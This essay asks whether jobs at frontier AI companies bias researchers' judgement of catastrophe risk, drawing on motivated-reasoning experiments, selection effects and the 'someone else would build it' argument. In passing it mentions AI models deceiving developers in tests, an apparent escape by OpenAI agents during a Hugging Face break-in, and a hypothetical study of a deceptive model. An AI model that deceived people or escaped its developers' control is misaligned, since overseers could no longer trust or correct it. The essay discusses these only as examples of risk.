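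These exceptions probably arise because closeness to the work and interest in its success have opposite effects on how people judge risk. At NASA, the two were split between the Marshall engineers, who studied the engines, and managers, who had to defend the programme to the government. Fouchier had both, as he ran the experiments and needed permission to continue them. The Rocketdyne engineers were in a similar position, since they were judging their own company's product. If this is right, a certainty trough should appear where an organisation gives the two roles to different people, but not where one person has both. A handful of cases can't establish that, but it explains them better than closeness alone.

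### What carries over to AI

Like Fouchier, many researchers at frontier companies are close to the work and have a stake in its success. Their closeness therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be more cautious than their managers.

The toxicology surveys also suggest a better question for AI researchers than the chance of extinction. Toxicologists' answers differed most clearly by employer when they had to interpret an unwelcome test result. Survey researchers could ask staff of frontier companies, academics and government evaluators an equivalent question about AI: "If a model deceives its developers in a test, can we be reasonably sure that it would deceive people in ordinary use?" They could also ask whether such tests are reliable in general. If company staff trusted the tests in general but doubted the alarming results, that would be better evidence of motivated reasoning than any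 comparison of catastrophe estimates.

Feynman's point about the seals also applies to AI. The limited damage from the Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence that the next escape will be harmless, because OpenAI had not intended its agents to escape.

The comparison only partly applies to AI, because Feynman could check NASA's figures against thousands of rocket flights, while nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. A very high or very low estimate of catastrophe risk may therefore go uncorrected for much longer than the shuttle managers' figure did.

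NASA's managers and Fouchier insisted that their work was almost perfectly safe, whereas many AI insiders publicly warn that theirs is dangerous. These cases are therefore weak evidence that AI insiders understate the total risk. They give more reason to check what insiders say about their own safeguards, because Fouchier's calculation was most wrong about his.

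## Do jobs change beliefs, or do beliefs decide who takes the job?

Jobs probably change beliefs, and beliefs probably also influence who takes the job. People whom experimenters randomly assign to a side come to believe more of that side's case, though often only moderately. But if people choose jobs that fit their existing beliefs, that alone could produce a large gap in beliefs between those who build AI and those who don't, even if nobody's reasoning is biased. Nobody appears to have collected the data on AI researchers that would show how much each effect matters.

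Ordinary comparisons between professions or employers can't show whether jobs change beliefs or beliefs decide who takes the job. Practising lawyers, for example, tend to predict results that favour their own clients, but Spamann (2024) repeats a warning that lawyers choose which side to work for. A lawyer who believes that most injured people deserve compensation may prefer to represent them. The gap between industry and university toxicologists has the same two possible causes.

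### How motivated reasoning works

The standard account of motivated reasoning is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), by the psychologist Kunda. The paper distinguishes between wanting an accurate answer and wanting a particular one. People who want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have used only part of what they know, or that on another day they might have justified the opposite conclusion.

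But people need reasons that would persuade a neutral observer, so they can't believe whatever they like. In a 1959 experiment, participants agreed to tell someone else that a dull task was very enjoyable. Afterwards they gave it an average rating of 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with about −0.45 among people who hadn't praised it. Their opinion had moved towards what they said, but they still rated the task well below "very enjoyable".

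On this account, an AI researcher who likes her job can't decide that AI is harmless if she has watched it misbehave, but she can look for respectable reasons to carry on. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have denied any inherent conflict between making AI safer and making it more capable, because more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Both companies also hope that powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe. These arguments may be right, but they are also the first ones an employee who wanted to keep her job would find, and she could sincerely believe that she had weighed both sides.

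Wanting to be accurate helps less than one might expect. People who know they will have to justify a judgement to others reason more carefully, but only if they know this before they see the evidence. People can also want to be accurate and want a particular conclusion at the same time. In another experiment that Kunda reviews, people watched a discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, but also liked them better. Someone can likewise study a danger closely and still be biased towards the conclusion she prefers.

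Later research on such experiments found that people change their attitudes mainly when they have freely chosen to do something with foreseeable bad consequences, which conflicts with their picture of themselves as decent and intelligent. Many AI researchers are in this position, since they chose their jobs after hearing the warnings. But the attitude change disappears when people have another way to restore their self-image. An employee who works on safety, or who plans to give most of her money away, may therefore have less need to deny the danger. This could be one reason some staff at frontier AI labs speak about it so openly, though nobody has tested the idea on them.

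### Giving people a side at random

Assigning roles at random removes selection, because the assignment doesn't depend on what anyone believes. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) describes a 1993 experiment in which 160 students read the same papers from a Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The researchers told half the students that they were the motorcyclist and half that they were the driver, then asked everyone to predict what a judge had awarded. The motorcyclists' predictions were on average $14,527 higher than the drivers', a difference of almost half the actual award of $30,560. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

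Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and others then varied when people learned their side, to find out when the bias began (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). One group learned their side before reading the papers. The other group read the papers and predicted the award before learning theirs. Each pair then had 30 minutes to negotiate a settlement and lost money for each delay. If people were only bargaining hard, the order should have made no difference. But about 28% of the pairs who knew their side from the start failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. This suggests that knowing their side affects how people read evidence more than it affects conclusions they have already reached.

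The effect of the order may be much smaller than that. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their side first, and this was entirely because they weighed the legal arguments in their own favour. But the effect was smaller than in the original, and a statistical analysis that combined the old and new evidence favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, which seems generous. There is more evidence for the difference in predictions between the two sides, which Stark and Milyavsky found again among 468 law students.

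People can reduce this bias, at least in a classroom. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students and asked some of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. Among those students, the gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676, compared with $21,783 among the rest, and 96% of pairs settled, compared with 65%. With only 49 pairs, the true reduction in the gap could be anywhere from about $3,000 to $31,000. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune.

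This remedy may work less well when people care more. Listing weaknesses improved the law students' predictions of the award, but it didn't change their views of what would be fair. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of practising lawyers in which listing weaknesses failed to reduce overconfidence about real cases. The researchers suspected that the lawyers had too much invested in the outcome. An AI researcher with ten years in the field has more invested than the students, who spent half an hour on a lawsuit.

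### Auditors, advisers and debaters

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the bias either. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which the rules didn't settle how a company should report its finances. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

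The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 points. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference between the groups was too small to rule out chance. But the auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned "auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after a scandal. They were also only imagining their client, so they had no business to lose.

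Moore and colleagues then tested whether people could put a role aside when paid to do so. They had 56 members of the public advise either the buyer or the seller of a company. After reporting to their clients, the advisers gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and they earned extra if it was close to independent experts' estimate of $14 million. These private estimates averaged $17.6 million among the sellers' advisers and $9.8 million among the buyers' advisers. When asked how much their role had influenced them, the advisers reported shifts that together explain about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

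How the advisers were paid made no significant difference. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains and some the prospect of future business. Even those on a fixed fee favoured their side. In a second group of 56 advisers, all on fixed fees, the two sides also disagreed ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Having a side to serve may therefore be enough to bias an adviser's judgment. But there were only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money.

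The advisers' private answers also count against guarded reporting, because the advisers had no reason to deceive the experimenters. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the wider problem "moral seduction", in which professionals don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) reports similar findings about people who take a legal role and then give their own verdict. Stark and Milyavsky report that the prospect of 100 euros for an accurate prediction did not reduce the bias in Engel and Glockner's experiment.

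*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied debaters at international competitions that randomly assign each team to one side of a motion. The debaters became more inclined to believe factual claims that helped their side, and more confident in its position, even though they might seem the people best able to argue for a view without believing it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

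These experiments are strong evidence that a role can change sincere beliefs, but they also suggest that the effect is limited. Babcock and colleagues report that motorcyclists' predictions in their earlier studies were almost twice the drivers'. If a job had the same effect on catastrophe estimates, two people who would otherwise both say 10% might end up at about 7% and 14%. That difference matters, but it is far too small to explain why some AI researchers say 1% and others 60%.

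### Choosing what to believe about a dangerous job

A bias can persist because it makes life more comfortable. *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (George Akerlof and William Dickens, 1982) presents an economic model of workers who know how dangerous a job is when they take it, but can choose to believe the risk is lower. This belief makes them less afraid, but when safety equipment later becomes available, workers who think they are safe don't buy it.

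Suppose a worker has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost her $200,000, an expected loss of $2,000 a year. If she believes the true risk, her fear is as unpleasant as losing $3,000 a year, and the fear shrinks in proportion if she believes the risk is lower. In the second year, she can pay $1,500 for equipment that prevents the accident and removes the fear. She buys it if the loss she expects plus the dollar equivalent of her fear is at least $1,500. She must therefore believe the risk is at least 0.3%, the level at which she expects to lose $600 and her fear is equivalent to losing $900.

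| Risk she believes in | Expected loss, year 1 | Fear, year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (the truth) | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,500 (equipment) | $6,500 |
| 0.3% | $2,000 | $900 | $1,500 (equipment) | $4,400 |
| 0% | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 (expected loss) | $4,000 |

Her best choice is to believe that the job is perfectly safe, even though the equipment is worth buying. If the equipment cost only $1,000, she would do better to keep some of her fear, because believing the risk was 0.2% would be enough to make her buy it, and her total would fall to $3,600. In this model, people deny a danger more readily when protection is expensive. A law that made everyone buy the $1,500 equipment would also help her, because she could believe the job was safe in the first year and still be protected in the second, for a total of $3,500. Akerlof and Dickens used their model to argue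 that safety laws can benefit workers who don't want them.

The model needs adjusting to fit AI, because most victims of a catastrophe would be people who don't work on it. Suppose that strangers suffered the accidents and the worker felt guilt instead of fear. Believing the truth would then cost her $4,500, for a year of guilt and then the equipment. Denial would cost her nothing, so it would save her $4,500, up from $2,500 before. An AI catastrophe could also kill the researchers, but each of them would bear only a tiny part of the total harm.

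The model is unrealistic in an important way, because it assumes people can simply choose their beliefs. Kunda's evidence suggests that people can hold a comfortable belief only if they can find reasons for it. A factory worker who sees her colleagues injured every month will struggle to believe that her job carries no risk. An AI researcher has more freedom in what to believe, because there is no past record from which to estimate the chance that AI will destroy civilisation.

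### The same gap without any bias

In Akerlof and Dickens's model, all workers start out knowing the true risk. Real applicants disagree about it before they apply, so those who take the job can have different beliefs about the risk from those who don't, even without self-deception.

Suppose the true risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%. Nobody knows this, but everyone makes an honest estimate. The estimates form a bell curve around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two thirds of them lie between 5% and 15%. Only people who put the risk below 8% are willing to work on AI.

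| Group | Share of people | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Those who join | 34% | 4.7% |
| Those who don't | 66% | 12.8% |
| Everyone | 100% | 10% |

(The averages come from the formula for part of a normal distribution: 10 − 5 × 0.368/0.345 for those who join and 10 + 5 × 0.368/0.655 for the rest. The curve gives a few people impossible estimates below zero, and counting those as zero raises the joiners' average only to 4.8%.)

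People outside the field would be nearly three times as worried as people inside it, even though the average of all the estimates would be exactly right and nobody would have changed their mind or reasoned badly. The people in the field would be those whose honest errors happened to make the risk look smaller. In reality, people also choose jobs for the salary or the intellectual interest, which would narrow the gap. If half the staff had joined without thinking about risk, the staff average would be about 7.3%.

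Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), in which several people can each take some action alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect judgement of whether it would do good. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one of them is too optimistic, and this becomes more likely as more people are able to act.

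Suppose, with the same numbers, that a system is worth building only if the risk is below 8%. The true risk is higher, so nobody should build it. A single company whose head makes an honest estimate has a 34% chance of going ahead. With five companies whose heads judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 88%, and with ten it is over 98%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this position should be less willing to act on their own judgement alone. If most well-informed people have declined to build something, a founder should treat their refusal as evidence about the risk.

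This simple example doesn't match what AI researchers say. Industry researchers and academics in the AI Impacts survey gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, and some senior staff at Anthropic give high estimates. People may instead choose jobs based on how they think a company affects the risk. Suppose a company adds 1 percentage point to total risk, honest estimates of its effect vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 2 points, and people apply only if they think the company lowers the risk. About 31% would apply. On average, they would believe the company lowers the risk by 1.3 points, while everyone else would believe it raises the risk by 2.0.

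Applicants and non-applicants could still give identical catastrophe estimates. An outsider who heard the staff talk about their company would wrongly suspect motivated reasoning. The staff would also be mistaken about the company's effect, since in this hypothetical it makes things worse.

### How to tell them apart

The most direct test would be to survey the same people before and after they join a frontier company, and to compare them with a similar group that didn't join, because news about AI changes everyone's views. Suppose new staff's average risk estimate falls from 5% to 4% in a year, while the average among applicants the company narrowly rejected rises from 5% to 8%. The job would then seem to have lowered staff estimates by 4 points relative to what they would otherwise have been. If both groups instead rose to 8%, the job would have had no visible effect, and any gap between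 staff and the general public would have to come from differences in who joins.

Even this test has two weaknesses. First, staff may lower their risk estimates for good reasons, such as seeing strong safeguards that outsiders haven't seen. Researchers could check this by showing the rejected applicants the same evidence. Second, someone who hopes to work at OpenAI may start persuading herself that the risk is low when she applies, or when she chooses a subject for her doctorate, so the first questionnaire would have to reach students early.

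Current employees can also be compared with people who have left, who no longer need to defend their employer. But Coxon and Zarkesh left partly because of what they had come to believe, so their views can't show how leaving affects the average employee. Their cases do show that working at a frontier company doesn't always prevent people from turning against it. People made redundant would be a more informative comparison, because they may have lost their jobs for reasons that have little to do with their views on AI. If they gave higher estimates of the risk after leaving, the job had probably either lowered their estimates or made them less willing to state them. Former staff who keep their shares would still have a financial interest in the company.

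A third method is to watch what people do with their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the personal home purchases of 400 mid-level managers in securitisation (the business of turning mortgages and other loans into tradable investments) in the years before the financial crisis. They compared the managers with lawyers who didn't specialise in property and financial analysts who followed large companies. If the managers had known that house prices would collapse, they should have sold their homes or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups increased their exposure to housing particularly aggressively.

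This is strong evidence that most of the managers weren't selling a product they expected to fail. But the study can't show whether optimists about housing chose to work in mortgage finance or working there made people optimistic.

It is hard to infer from researchers' personal choices whether they expect human extinction, because nobody can profit from having predicted it. A researcher who expects a catastrophe within ten years might stop saving for retirement, but so might one who expects AI to make everyone rich. Selling company shares is also weak evidence, since any sensible person with most of her wealth in one company would sell some. Personal choices should be more informative about ordinary harms. For example, whether engineers let their own children talk to the company's chatbot unsupervised would be some evidence of how far they trust its safeguards.

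### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, is the best-known AI researcher to suggest that he had engaged in motivated reasoning. He had known the arguments about catastrophic risk for years without taking them very seriously, but he changed his mind within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He has since written that researchers, including himself, find it hard to accept that work they are proud of might do great harm.

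Bengio's account fits Kunda's theory well but is weak evidence for it. If people can't observe their own bias while it operates, he must have reconstructed his explanation afterwards. ChatGPT was also new evidence, so even an unbiased researcher could have dismissed the danger in 2020, when capable systems seemed far away, and taken it seriously in 2023. And because Bengio worked at a university, his account is more about attachment to a field and a life's work than loyalty to an employer.

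Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, had similar careers and saw much the same public evidence. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, while LeCun stayed at Meta until late 2025 and continued to reject them. Meta may have shaped LeCun's opinion, or he may have stayed because he already held it, and three people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

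### Employees' shares

Staff at frontier companies now have unusually large sums at stake. In *AI's Economic Reckoning*, Guggenheim reported in July 2026 that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon have tens of millions of dollars, and some would have billions, as the companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan reports that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of more than $1 trillion. Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion, at which point an employee who owns 0.001% of the company would have $20 million. Current and former OpenAI staff already sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025.

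These figures show that a motive exists, but not that it affects anyone's judgement. They also don't include how much a typical researcher owns, so nobody can use them to check whether people with more shares worry less. Samuel Marks reports that the most senior staff at AI companies, who usually own the most, worry the most. If the experiment with the advisers is a good guide, the size of the reward may matter less than being on a side, so a junior researcher with few shares could be as biased as a founder.

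A company could use its own records to test whether money changes beliefs. Staff who join shortly before a sharp rise in the share price often become much richer than colleagues who join shortly after it and do the same work. The two groups should hold similar views when they arrive. If the richer group later became more confident in the company's safeguards than the other, money would be a likely cause.

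Staff can also have a financial motive without being greedy. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Guggenheim, and many of the company's staff have joined a scheme that matches their donations. Someone who plans to give her shares to charity still wants them to be worth a lot, and she may even find it easier to justify staying, since every rise in the price would help the causes she supports.

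### Is it bias, or a different starting point?

Some apparent bias may be sound reasoning from different beliefs. Kunda acknowledges that critics made this objection in the 1970s, when they argued that people's prior expectations could explain the evidence for motivated reasoning. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised it again in *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020). They point out that many studies compare how people with different politics judge the same evidence. Such people usually start with different beliefs about the facts, and those beliefs could explain their different judgments without motivated reasoning.

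Suppose a study reports that an AI model deceives people in ordinary use. Two researchers agree that there is a 50% chance that the study's method is sound. If it is sound, the result is correct, and if it is flawed, the result is no better than a coin toss. The researchers differ only in how likely they thought deception was before they saw the study.

| | Sceptical researcher | Worried researcher |
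|---|---|---|
| Chance of deception, before the study | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of deception, after the study | 25% | 92% |
| Chance that the method was sound, after the study | 17% | 62% |

A sceptic and a worried researcher can both reason perfectly about the same study and both become more worried, yet disagree about its quality. The sceptic now thinks the study was probably flawed, while the worried researcher thinks it was probably sound. If the sceptic worked for the company that made the AI model being studied, most people would accuse her of protecting her employer.

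People may take jobs that fit what they already believe, and this possibility seriously weakens comparisons between existing groups. The problem applies to the toxicologists who doubted alarming animal tests, and it would apply if survey researchers asked AI staff a similar question about deceptive models. To address it, the researchers would have to ask what each person believed before seeing the result, and then check whether the result changed that belief less than it should have.

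The objection is much weaker against the randomised experiments. Motorcyclists and drivers had the same beliefs on average before the researchers gave them a side, so different starting points can't explain why they ended up $14,527 apart. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the gap to selective evaluation of information. It is less certain that the students *wanted* to believe their side. Moore and colleagues suggest that arguing for one side may simply make its arguments easier to remember. The role distorts judgement either way, but if memory is the cause, a year of writing a company's presentations could bias even an employee who feels no loyalty to it.

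### Critics have interests too

Safety researchers and public critics of AI have reasons to give high estimates of the risk. Their grants, jobs and reputations depend partly on other people taking the danger seriously, and someone who has warned of catastrophe for years would find it embarrassing to conclude that there was little to fear. Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to develop safer AI, so his interests no longer favour the same conclusion as they did in 2020. The money at stake is usually far less than the value of an employee's shares in a frontier AI company, but belonging to a side may be enough to bias someone.

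Some safety researchers also stand to benefit indirectly if the companies they worry about succeed. Guggenheim describes a San Francisco event in July 2026 on how to spend the new AI fortunes. Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic group Coefficient Giving, told the audience that people working on AI safety should expect "world historical increases" in donations. A researcher whose next grant comes from Anthropic's shareholders might be reluctant to call for measures that would ruin Anthropic, however likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

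Selection affects safety researchers as well. Suppose the true risk is again 10%, and people take up safety work only if they estimate it at above 12%. Their estimates would average 15.3%, more than three times the 4.7% average among those who build AI, and again nobody would have reasoned badly. The midpoint between the two averages matches the true risk here, but only because the two cut-offs are equally far from it. If people took up safety work only when they thought the risk was above 20%, their estimates would average about 21.9%, and the midpoint would be 13.3%.

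## Is "someone else would build it anyway" a good reason to take part?

This is a good reason for some people, especially those whom the company could easily replace with someone less careful. It is weakest for the gifted researchers whom companies compete hardest to hire, because they are likely to make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Company leaders who rely on it also commit themselves to supporting a limit on all companies at once, including their own.

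The replacement argument is that taking part does little or no harm because someone else, perhaps someone worse, would do the work anyway. Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known example in AI when he left Google in May 2023. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. His choice of the word "excuse" suggests that he wasn't convinced. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide huge losses as Enron's chief financial officer and later went to prison, rejected this excuse explicitly. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

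### What a job can permit

Some people instead defend dangerous work by saying that it is their job. Role morality is the view that a job or office can permit or require acts that would be wrong for someone outside it. The standard example is the defence lawyer, who may try to free a client she believes is guilty and make a truthful witness look unreliable. She would be wrong to do this to a neighbour in a private quarrel. In court, a prosecutor argues the other side, a judge enforces the rules and a jury decides, so her one-sidedness is supposed to help produce fair verdicts.

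The philosopher David Luban argued in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988) that this defence is only as strong as the legal system behind it. A lawyer has to show that the institution is good, that it needs her role, that the role needs a certain duty, and that the duty requires what she did. Luban thinks criminal defence lawyers can usually show this, because they protect individuals against a powerful state. He is much less sympathetic to lawyers who use the same tactics for a rich company against a poorer opponent.

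Applbaum (2000) is stricter. He argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* that institutions ordinarily cannot "mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. He imagines a country called Badland, where people cheat and poison one another for their own benefit. In neighbouring Roland, people do the same things on behalf of clients and take pride in their professionalism, but their victims are no better off. Applbaum also distinguishes what a society may allow from what a person may do. A government could be right to let companies compete to build AI even if an engineer would be wrong to build a particular system.

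AI researchers would need some institution to act as the court, and none of the candidates fits well. Rival AI companies are all trying to build AI, so they don't argue opposite sides as lawyers do, and none of them represents the people AI might harm. Peer reviewers mainly check whether results are correct. A regulator could act as the judge, but the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were still asking for the tools to slow AI down, which suggests that they don't think any regulator has them yet. The closest match may be a safety team with the power to stop a release. But unlike the judge and opposing lawyers in a trial, the safety team, the product team and the executive who decides between them all work for the same company.

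An engineer's role can settle smaller questions. For example, she can reasonably leave privacy law to the company's lawyers, provided they do their job. But her job description can't justify exposing the public to a risk of catastrophe, so she needs another argument. The usual one is that someone else would build the technology anyway.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams published a story about a choice like the one many AI researchers face. George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague tells him about a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

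A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their consequences, seems bound to say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this was far from obvious. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and a theory that makes George's duty depend on a stranger's plans leaves no room for his integrity. But Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs consequences. In a companion story, a man can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought he should probably shoot.

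George would do less harm than his rival partly because he would work with less enthusiasm, so his example justifies taking part more for reluctant employees than for enthusiastic ones. Few AI researchers who use the replacement argument promise to work slowly, and some of the companies that describe themselves as careful build the most capable systems in the world.

In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) admits that the replacement argument is very hard to challenge if only consequences count. But he distinguishes it from the claim that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager could notice what any single bandit took, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover answers this second claim by dividing the harm, so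 that each bandit is responsible for a hundred beans. In the same way, if a thousand engineers together add 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, each adds about 0.001 points, which is small but isn't zero. Dividing the harm doesn't answer an engineer who says that someone else would do her work if she refused.

### Counting what one person adds

Even if only consequences count, comparing oneself with the runner-up for the job leaves out a lot. A fuller estimate would be:

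own contribution = (harm I would do − harm my replacement would do) + effect on speed + effect on rivals + effect on what others think acceptable

Each part can be positive or negative. A skilled researcher may help a dangerous system get built sooner, which leaves less time to prepare for it. Her results may also push rivals to hurry. A respected scientist makes it easier for her students to join a company by joining it herself, and harder by publicly refusing.

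Hana and Viktor, for example, both have offers from a frontier company, and each would do the job more carefully than the runner-up, lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. Hana is as productive as her runner-up, but Viktor is exceptionally talented, and his ideas would bring a dangerous system forward by a week. If each extra year of preparation lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, losing a week raises it by about 0.019 points, which is more than Viktor's extra care would lower it.

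| Change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points | Hana | Viktor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra care | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Extra speed | 0 | +0.019 |
| Own contribution | −0.010 | +0.009 |

(The table assumes that neither of them affects rivals or what others think acceptable.)

"Someone else would build it anyway" is a good reason for Hana to take part but not for Viktor, though he is just as careful as she is. Speeding up the work by just under four days would have been enough to cancel the benefit of his care.

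Viktor could reply that faster progress also saves lives, because AI may cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, or 1.15 million a week. Even if the new system prevented every death from the day it arrived, getting it a week sooner would save fewer people than the 1.5 million expected deaths from an extra 0.019 percentage points of extinction risk among 8 billion people. But this comparison depends on how much a year of preparation lowers the risk. If the reduction were less than 0.75 percentage points, speed would save more lives than the added risk would be expected to take, on the wildly optimistic assumption that the system prevents every death. Researchers who disagree about whether to join may disagree because they have different views of how much safer more time would make the world.

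A company has little reason to make a very generous offer if the next-best candidate is nearly as good, so such an offer is evidence against the replacement argument. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

If Hana takes the job, the runner-up may go to a rival, so the field gains a researcher even though her employer would have filled the post anyway. Her decision then affects how many people build AI as well as where each of them works. This effect is hard to measure, but it almost always makes the replacement argument weaker than it looks if you consider only one company.

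### "Someone worse would do it"

Applbaum warns against confusing "if I don't do it, someone else will" with "if I don't do it, someone else will do it more viciously". He thinks the first claim justifies little even if true, and that the second would justify a lot but is usually false. Politicians and companies tend to prefer the second. When members of parliament wanted to suspend British arms sales to Saudi Arabia in 2016, Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would fill the gap with "nothing like the same compunctions".

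Anthropic makes the same kind of case for building AI. In its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, it called its position "a calculated bet". It argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others who care less about safety. If true, that would be a good reason, and it could even satisfy Applbaum, who asks for reasons that the people harmed could reasonably accept. Everyone is exposed to an AI catastrophe, so everyone gains if a company lowers the total risk. The argument is much weaker for ordinary harms such as bad health advice, unless the people harmed would otherwise have used a rival's worse chatbot.

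Every company can say that someone worse would take its place. If they mean each other, the least careful company must be wrong, because it has no worse rival. The claim has also led to more competitors, even if the founders were sincere. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, and Elon Musk presented xAI as a safer alternative.

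If the companies all mean an outsider, however, they can all be right. Suppose five careful companies compete with a careless sixth. If any one of the five quits, total risk rises from 10% to 10.5%, but if all six slow down under an agreement that inspectors can enforce, it falls to 5%. Each careful company is right not to quit alone, but it would be wrong to conclude that carrying on is the best anyone can do. Axios calls the real situation a prisoner's dilemma, and reports that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" said no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

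The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament, according to openparliament.ca, that company leaders are frightened of what they are building but generally don't believe anyone can stop the race. He thinks they are wrong, because governments could restrict the huge quantities of chips that the race depends on. He also said the leaders are motivated by wanting to make "tons of money" and by believing that somebody else would do it.

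A company that sincerely argues that someone else would build the technology anyway should want a limit that applies to both itself and its rivals. Supporting inspections of its own data centres, or a limit that would delay its own next model, would be much better evidence of sincerity than endorsing a letter that asks for better tools, which commits it to very little.

### How people use the excuse

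Economists have tested what people do when they can tell themselves that someone else will do the harm anyway. Falk and colleagues offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to agree to the gassing of mice. Of those who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which would die if even one member took the money. In the groups, 58.6% took it and every mouse died. (Laboratories had bred the mice for research but couldn't use them, and would have gassed them all without the experiment.)

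With so few people, the true difference could be from almost nothing to about 25 points. But the effect appeared again when the choice was between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. In an earlier version of the same paper, Falk and Szech (2017) report that 39.7% of people kept the money when they decided alone and 58.3% when they decided in groups. When group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, 72.1% kept it.

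The mouse experiment also shows how a correct replacement argument can lead to a bad result. Given how people behaved, the chance that all seven of someone's partners would refuse was about 0.21% (0.414⁷), so most people who took the money could truthfully say that refusing would almost certainly have changed nothing. If only consequences counted, refusing made sense only for someone who would have paid about €4,800 to save the eight mice (€10 ÷ 0.0021). Falk and colleagues estimate that the average participant valued their lives at about €71. Yet if everyone had refused, each person would have given up €10, and the group would have saved mice that the average participant valued at about seven times that amount.

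Many participants overestimated their own influence, and this made them behave better. A quarter of them thought there was more than a 35% chance that their choice would decide the outcome. Of the 17 who expected all their partners to refuse, only one took the money. But about 18% of those certain they would make no difference refused anyway. They may have agreed with Fastow that another person's willingness to do wrong is no excuse.

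A clear social norm may weaken the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) reported that people used this excuse when there was no norm, but not when a norm condemned the selfish act. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) write only that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse.

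A later experiment found that a norm against harmful trades was not enough to prevent them. In Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman's *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), five buyers and five sellers traded for small profits, and each trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. Participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in every version of the market. When each trader could trade only one unit, 16% still tried to make the least profitable trades, and with a limit of three units, 32% did. When any trader could serve the entire market, so that nobody could prevent a trade by abstaining, 83% did.

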